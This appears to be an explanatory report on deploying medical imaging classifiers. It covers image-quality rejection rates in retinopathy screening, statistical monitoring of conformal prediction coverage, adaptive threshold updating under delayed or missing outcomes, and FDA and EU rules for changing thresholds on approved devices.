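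The filter can also reject images that people can read. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked 4,537 photographs from 45 sites that routinely used Google's system in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. The system rejected 20.9% of them, while specialists found 13.1% ungradable. *Automated Identification of Different Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2024) reports that another system, used with a handheld camera, could not grade 20 of 327 patients (6.1%) whose photographs experts had graded.

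Images from some patients are much more likely to be rejected than images from others. In the Indian study, the system rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that clouded lenses and pupils that don't open fully may be the reason. The disease can also make a picture hard to grade. *Retinograd-AI* (2025) describes a filter for a different kind of retinal image, used for inherited eye diseases. It accepted 93.1% of images from patients with one faulty gene and 27.1% from patients with another. It also accepted 80.2% of images from White patients and 67.7% from Asian and mixed-race patients, though differences in age or disease might explain part of that gap.

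A filter can also accept images it should refuse. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), another Indian study, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. The software rejected only four of the 50 and graded the rest. A low rejection rate can therefore mean that the photographs are good or that the filter doesn't work, and a clinic needs people to check some of the pictures to tell which.

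### Who pays for a refusal

Developers often leave rejected images out of their accuracy figures. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review in which nearly 31 studies did so. Suppose 100 patients have serious eye disease, the filter rejects 20 of them, and the classifier detects 76 of the other 80. The published sensitivity is 95%, but the programme detects anywhere from 76 of the 100, if none of the rejected patients see a specialist, to 96, if all of them see one who finds the disease.

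The outcome for rejected patients depends on whether they attend another appointment, and attendance can be lowest where rejection is most common. In the Temple study, follow-up rates were 58% in primary care and 80% in the eye clinics. If those rates hold for patients with ungradable photographs, about 18 of every 100 people screened in primary care would end up with no reading of their eyes, compared with about 3 in the eye clinics. Accuracy calculated only on accepted photographs would not count these patients.

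Rejections also send more patients to specialists. In the Indian sample, the system rejected 947 photographs and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674. That programme refers patients for either result. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which the software found 36% of images ungradable, against 16% for the ophthalmologist, and referred 41% of cases instead of 24%.

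In Thailand, about 200 retinal specialists serve around 4.5 million people with diabetes, and the government aims to screen 60% of them every year. If the software rejected a fifth of those 2.7 million patients, each specialist would get about 2,700 extra referrals a year.

A clinic could reduce these referrals by loosening the filter. Brant and colleagues note that each institution can in principle adjust the cut-off, which Google set strictly to keep the grades accurate. A looser cut-off would send the classifier blurrier pictures, so patients at clinics with poor equipment would travel less but get more wrong grades.

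The Thai researchers instead changed what happened after a rejection. Under the amended protocol, eye specialists first reviewed the rejected pictures together with the patient's medical records, and the patient had to travel only if the specialist thought it necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). In the larger trial at nine Thai primary care sites, specialists read every image as a safeguard, but the programme still referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable pictures (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). Remote review spares patients a journey, but it takes up the time of specialists, whose shortage was the reason for using the software.

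## Detecting a shift and updating thresholds after deployment

A threshold that is right at launch can become wrong months later, when a scanner gets new software or a clinic starts to receive sicker patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a surveillance plan. It describes current checks as manual and sporadic, and proposes that a hospital first test whether its data have changed, then whether performance has dropped by more than a margin it chose in advance.

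### Counting misses

The most direct check is to draw a random sample of recent patients, establish their diagnoses and count the prediction sets that omit the correct diagnosis. This count varies by chance, so the hospital needs a cut-off for raising an alarm. The table shows how well this check works at a 90% coverage target.

| Labelled cases | Misses that raise the alarm | Chance of an alarm if coverage is 90% | Chance of an alarm if coverage is 80% |
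|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 or more | 2% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% |
| 200 | 28 or more | 4% | 99% |

A hospital needs about 80 cases to detect a fall in coverage from 90% to 80% four times in five, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 85% as reliably takes about 250 cases. Detecting a fall to 80% for a single disease with 2% prevalence takes about 80 patients who have the disease, or about 4,000 patients in all.

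An alarm doesn't prove that anything has changed since launch, because a threshold computed from 100 calibration cases can easily have a true coverage of 87% from the first day. Recomputing the threshold from fresh local cases corrects it whether it was off from the start or has become outdated.

Hospitals can get labels more cheaply from existing reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with a classifier's predictions. But extraction errors distort the measured coverage. Suppose a test with two possible labels gives 80 of 100 patients only the correct label, 10 both labels and 10 only the wrong label. If 10% of the extracted diagnoses in each group are wrong, 8 of the 80 correct labels look wrong and 1 of the 10 wrong labels looks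 correct, so the measured coverage is 83% when the true coverage is 90%.

### Betting on p-values

Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. With a 4% chance of a false alarm each month, a hospital whose coverage never changes has a 39% chance of at least one in a year.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that allows continuous checking using the conformal p-value of each patient's true diagnosis. This p-value is at or below α when the prediction set omits that diagnosis. While patients remain exchangeable with the calibration cases, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the scores rise, too many p-values fall near 0.

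The method treats this as a betting game. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, in one simple version, multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each patient. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.45, one of 0.20 by 1.30 and one of 0.90 by 0.60, so these three patients leave a stake of 1.13. If the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1 and no betting strategy has a positive expected gain. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the hospital checks it. This limit requires each p-value to be independent of the earlier ones, so the monitor must add each new case to the calibration set.

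How fast the stake grows depends on the shape of the shift. Suppose a new scanner raises all scores, so that p-values shift towards 0 with density 2(1 − p) and coverage falls to 81%. The stake then takes about 23 patients on average to reach 20. But if coverage falls to 80% and the p-values above 0.1 stay evenly spread, the same bet takes thousands of patients. A bet that doubles the stake after each miss and multiplies it by 8/9 otherwise would take about 70. Prinster and colleagues hedge by splitting the stake across several bets and moving it between them.

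Their own contribution is to weight the p-values by density ratios, so that a mild change in the patient mix doesn't raise an alarm. A second test uses only the inputs. If the main test raises an alarm and the inputs haven't changed, the link between inputs and disease has probably changed. They illustrate this with simulated data in which age is the only input. Computing the weights on whole images would bring back the problem of recognisable scanners.

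### What a hospital can see without diagnoses

Set sizes, refusals and input statistics are available on the first day, before any diagnosis is confirmed, but each can reveal only some changes.

| Signal | Changes it can reveal | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Set sizes and share of empty sets | Images that make the classifier hesitate | Confident errors |
| Share of refusals | Images unlike the stored examples | Differences that the network's representation ignores |
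| How often each diagnosis comes first | A change in prevalence | A new scanner with small effects on the outputs |
| Statistics of the images or records | A new scanner or patient mix | A change in prevalence, if the disease is subtle |

The signals sometimes work well, as with the jump in empty sets from one of the kidney-disease classifiers in Boston. *The dashboard says "perfect"*, a study of intrusion detection in computer networks, uses the share of abstentions as an alarm that requires no retraining. But in the handwritten-digit experiment, sets shrank as coverage collapsed, and COMPOSER abstained on almost the same share of patient-hours at a new hospital as at the old ones.

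None of these signals can detect a change in labelling habits, because such a change does not alter the images or the classifier's outputs. Tests also commonly detect shifts that have almost no effect on coverage, as happened on one of Lee's supply-chain tasks. The prostate study needed only 10 to 49 slides to detect its shifts, but that small number is weak evidence of how much coverage was lost.

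### Estimating accuracy from prediction sets

Some methods try to estimate performance itself from unlabelled cases. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) presents one for commercial devices whose users can see only the output probabilities. The method computes a threshold on labelled source cases and uses it to form prediction sets for the new site's patients. It then averages the probabilities within each set, and averages those results over all patients.

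For example, a patient with the set {naevus 0.55, melanoma 0.30} contributes the average, 0.425, and a patient with {naevus 0.95} contributes 0.95, so the estimated accuracy for the two is 69%. Hard cases tend to get longer sets with lower averages, which lowers the estimate. If every set holds only the most probable diagnosis, the estimate is the average confidence.

The researchers tested the method on skin photographs from a second atlas, mammograms from other scanners and an outside hospital, and lymph-node slides from another hospital. The table gives the error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for one network, averaged over five training runs. The conformal columns use the version that sets its coverage level from the average confidence on the new images. The "no change" column gives the error from assuming that accuracy stayed the same.

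| Task and new setting | True accuracy, old to new | No change | Conformal estimate | Conformal estimate after temperature scaling | Best rival after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, second atlas | 37% to 51% | 14 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Breast density, scanner 2 | 70% to 58% | 12 | 21.4 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Breast density, scanner 3 | 70% to 68% | 2 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
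| Breast density, scanner 4 | 70% to 51% | 19 | 24.4 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Breast density, outside hospital | 67% to 52% | 15 | 21.1 | 11.7 | 8.2 |
| Lymph-node tumour, other hospital | 99% to 85% | 14 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Without temperature scaling, the conformal estimate was better than most rivals, but for all four mammography shifts it was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. The network was overconfident, and averaging its probabilities carried that overconfidence into the estimate. The estimate's error on skin conditions was only 1.1 points, but scaling increased it. A second version of the method, which uses the source accuracy to set the level, did best on skin conditions after scaling, with an error of 0.8 points. No rival was best in every comparison, so a hospital would not know in advance which method to trust.

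Hospitals can apply temperature scaling to a commercial product without access to the network's raw outputs (logits), provided the product reports a probability for every diagnosis with enough decimal places. They can divide the logarithms of those probabilities by the temperature instead, because the logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant, which cancels when the scaled values are converted back to probabilities. Lu and colleagues doubt that hospitals could use temperature scaling with most commercial products, because the method divides the logits.

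The method also estimates accuracy. Coverage depends both on accuracy and on how often the larger sets include the correct diagnosis when the classifier's first choice is wrong. Later work has mostly sought better labels or weaker assumptions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimates performance at a different hospital when outcomes exist for only some patients. Its method was tested on three eICU hospitals whose patients differ from the database average in age, race and ethnicity. Dolin and colleagues still list monitoring with few labels as an open problem.

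### Is it the images or the disease?

A hospital that detects a change needs to know its cause, because reweighting by diagnosis corrects a change in prevalence and can do harm after a change of scanner. At MICCAI 2025, a medical-imaging conference, Roschewitz and colleagues presented a way to tell the two apart without new diagnoses:

1. Compare the classifier's outputs on new and reference images, with one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per diagnosis. Also compare numerical summaries of the images from a separate network, which learned from everyday photographs without labels. If neither comparison finds a difference, stop.
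2. Estimate the prevalence among the new images from the classifier's outputs.
3. Resample the labelled reference images to match that prevalence, and compare the image summaries again. If the difference has gone, the cause is prevalence alone.
4. If a difference remains, the images have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, prevalence has changed too.

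The two comparisons in step 1 complement each other. On 1,000 Spanish chest X-rays, comparing image summaries detected every change in the mix of scanners or of men and women, but only 65% of the changes in pneumonia prevalence from 4% to 20%. Comparing outputs was better at detecting changes in prevalence, and using both comparisons brought detection close to 100%.

With 500 images, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts, averaged over chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. It recognised 75% of the cases in which the share of women and the prevalence changed together.

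Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a scanner change from a change in patients. A hospital can often do so by checking its records for when it bought a machine. The tests were also easier than a real deployment, because the researchers changed the proportions of scanners and patients already in their collections. A scanner that appears nowhere in the reference images could distort the outputs from which step 2 estimates prevalence. With few images, the statistical tests in step 3 can also miss a real difference, and the method then identifies prevalence as the only cause.

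### Adjusting α after every outcome

A hospital can also correct the threshold continuously, without diagnosing the cause. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value αₜ that changes after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the set for patient t omitted the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the value moves. The threshold for patient t is the calibration score at level 1 − αₜ, so a lower αₜ gives longer sets.

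With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005 (the γ Gibbs and Candès used), αₜ rises by 0.0005 after each covered patient and falls by 0.0045 after each miss.

| Patient | αₜ | Set contains the diagnosis | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | yes | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | no | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | yes | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | no | 0.0920 |

Nine covered patients cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level on average only when coverage is 90%.

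At the hospital with blurry photographs, the old threshold covers 78% of patients. If αₜ has to fall from 0.10 to 0.03 to restore 90%, and the miss rate falls linearly with αₜ, then αₜ gets halfway there in about 80 patients. The whole adjustment produces (0.10 − 0.03)/0.005 = 14 extra misses. A larger γ would reduce that number but make the sets swing between too long and too short. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four later methods that address the choice of γ.

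Gibbs and Candès prove that after T patients the overall miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

whatever happens to the data. With the values above, this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1.8 points after 10,000. The bound covers the worst case, but it shows that the guarantee belongs to the long run. It also says nothing about individual patients. A program that returned every diagnosis for nine patients in ten and an empty set for the tenth would have perfect long-run coverage.

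With a single αₜ for all patients, the misses can still concentrate in a rare disease. The hospital could keep a separate αₜ for each diagnosis, but only patients with that diagnosis would update it. For a diagnosis with 2% prevalence, moving αₜ halfway to its new level in the example would take about 4,000 patients instead of 80.

### Late outcomes

The rule assumes that each outcome arrives before the next patient, but a biopsy can take a week. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version in which outcomes arrive τ cases late. It behaves like τ separate sequences, each updated once every τ cases, and the long-run bound grows in proportion to τ. If results arrive 100 patients late, the blurry-photograph hospital has 100 separate values that must each fall from 0.10 to 0.03, so it has 1,400 extra misses instead of 14. *Online Conformal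 Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also handles delays by running interleaved copies.

The hospital can instead keep one αₜ and update it whenever an outcome arrives, as *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) does in a theoretical extension. This is much faster, but it can overshoot. In the example, nothing changes for the first 100 patients. Misses from that period then keep lowering αₜ after it reaches 0.03, to about 0.005. Until αₜ recovers, many sets would list nearly every diagnosis.

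El Halabi and Brandt argue that the effect of a delay depends on how long past errors stay informative. By that reasoning, a week's delay is harmless after a hospital buys a scanner it will keep for years, but may be too long in an outbreak that peaks within a month. Their evidence comes from simulated forecast errors, and the ratio of the delay to the time that errors stay informative explained the results well for only some kinds of data.

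### Outcomes that nobody checks

Missing outcomes are a more serious problem, because doctors don't investigate patients at random. Suppose a skin classifier returns either {naevus} or {naevus, melanoma}, and doctors biopsy only patients with the second set. Every biopsied patient's set contains the right answer, so no misses reach the update rule. After 200 biopsies, αₜ has risen from 0.10 to 0.20. This lowers the threshold, which removes melanoma from more sets, and nobody biopsies those patients either.

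*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a related case, in which the true label becomes visible only if the prediction set contains it. A missing label therefore always means that the set excluded the true label. The method doesn't transfer directly to clinics, where a label is usually missing because nobody checked for it.

Treatment can cause the opposite error. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that an intervention after a high-risk prediction can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. If the set was {will deteriorate} and treatment worked, the record shows a miss, and the rule makes future sets larger than necessary.

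The best protection is to choose some patients at random for full investigation, regardless of their prediction sets, and to update the thresholds using only those patients. The same sample can be used to count misses. A biopsy of a mole that looks harmless would be hard to justify, but a second expert reading of a random 5% of X-rays is feasible.

### Tests on patients

Nobody seems to have tested this kind of updating on a diagnostic classifier in routine care. The closest clinical test was in anaesthesia, where monitors measure the outcome automatically within a minute. In *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag for Shift-Robust Intraoperative EEG*, Jia (2026) predicted a lower limit for each patient's blood pressure over the next 30 seconds, with a target of 5% of readings falling below it. Jia calibrated the limit on the stable middle phase of surgery and tested it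 on 524 new operations at the same Seoul hospital, including the less stable beginning and end.

A fixed threshold missed 5.11% of the time overall but 7.60% among older patients with a cuff instead of an arterial line. Jia then updated the threshold from each patient's own recent errors, using a method related to adaptive conformal inference that also reacts to the accumulated error, and the overall miss rate was 4.95%. Among the older cuff patients, the 90th percentile of patients' miss rates fell from 12.75% to 8.61%, so some patients were still far above the target. A method with weights and separate group thresholds missed only 1.40% of the time, but its limits were on average 13.4 mmHg below the prediction, compared with 8.9 mmHg for the updated threshold.

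Hospital admission is another outcome that is quickly known for every patient. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits in Western Australia from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. The data drifted substantially, even though the hospital stayed the same. Their remedy was to retrain the model every quarter or half-year, which would require a new threshold each time.

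### Changing the threshold on an approved device

A new threshold changes which diagnoses a device reports, so a regulator may treat it as a change to the device. In the United States, a manufacturer must file a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*.

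In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a predetermined change control plan for an AI device include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The changes may differ between sites. A manufacturer could therefore include local recalibration in the plan, specifying the number of cases, the formula for the threshold and the lowest acceptable coverage, and then adjust each hospital's threshold without a new submission. If the threshold moves after every patient, the plan would also need to limit how far it may move.

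European rules are similar. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body, the organisation that certifies higher-risk devices, must approve changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance. Under the AI Act, if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. Most of these duties are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

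None of these rules requires a hospital to check the coverage of prediction sets on its own patients, or a device to report its uncertainty for each patient. The FDA's guidance only makes recommendations. The European device rules require manufacturers to state the limits of a diagnostic device's accuracy, and the AI Act will require them to include accuracy figures in the instructions and to monitor the device after release. The Act will also require hospitals to follow the instructions, so European hospitals would have to check coverage locally if a manufacturer's instructions called for it.
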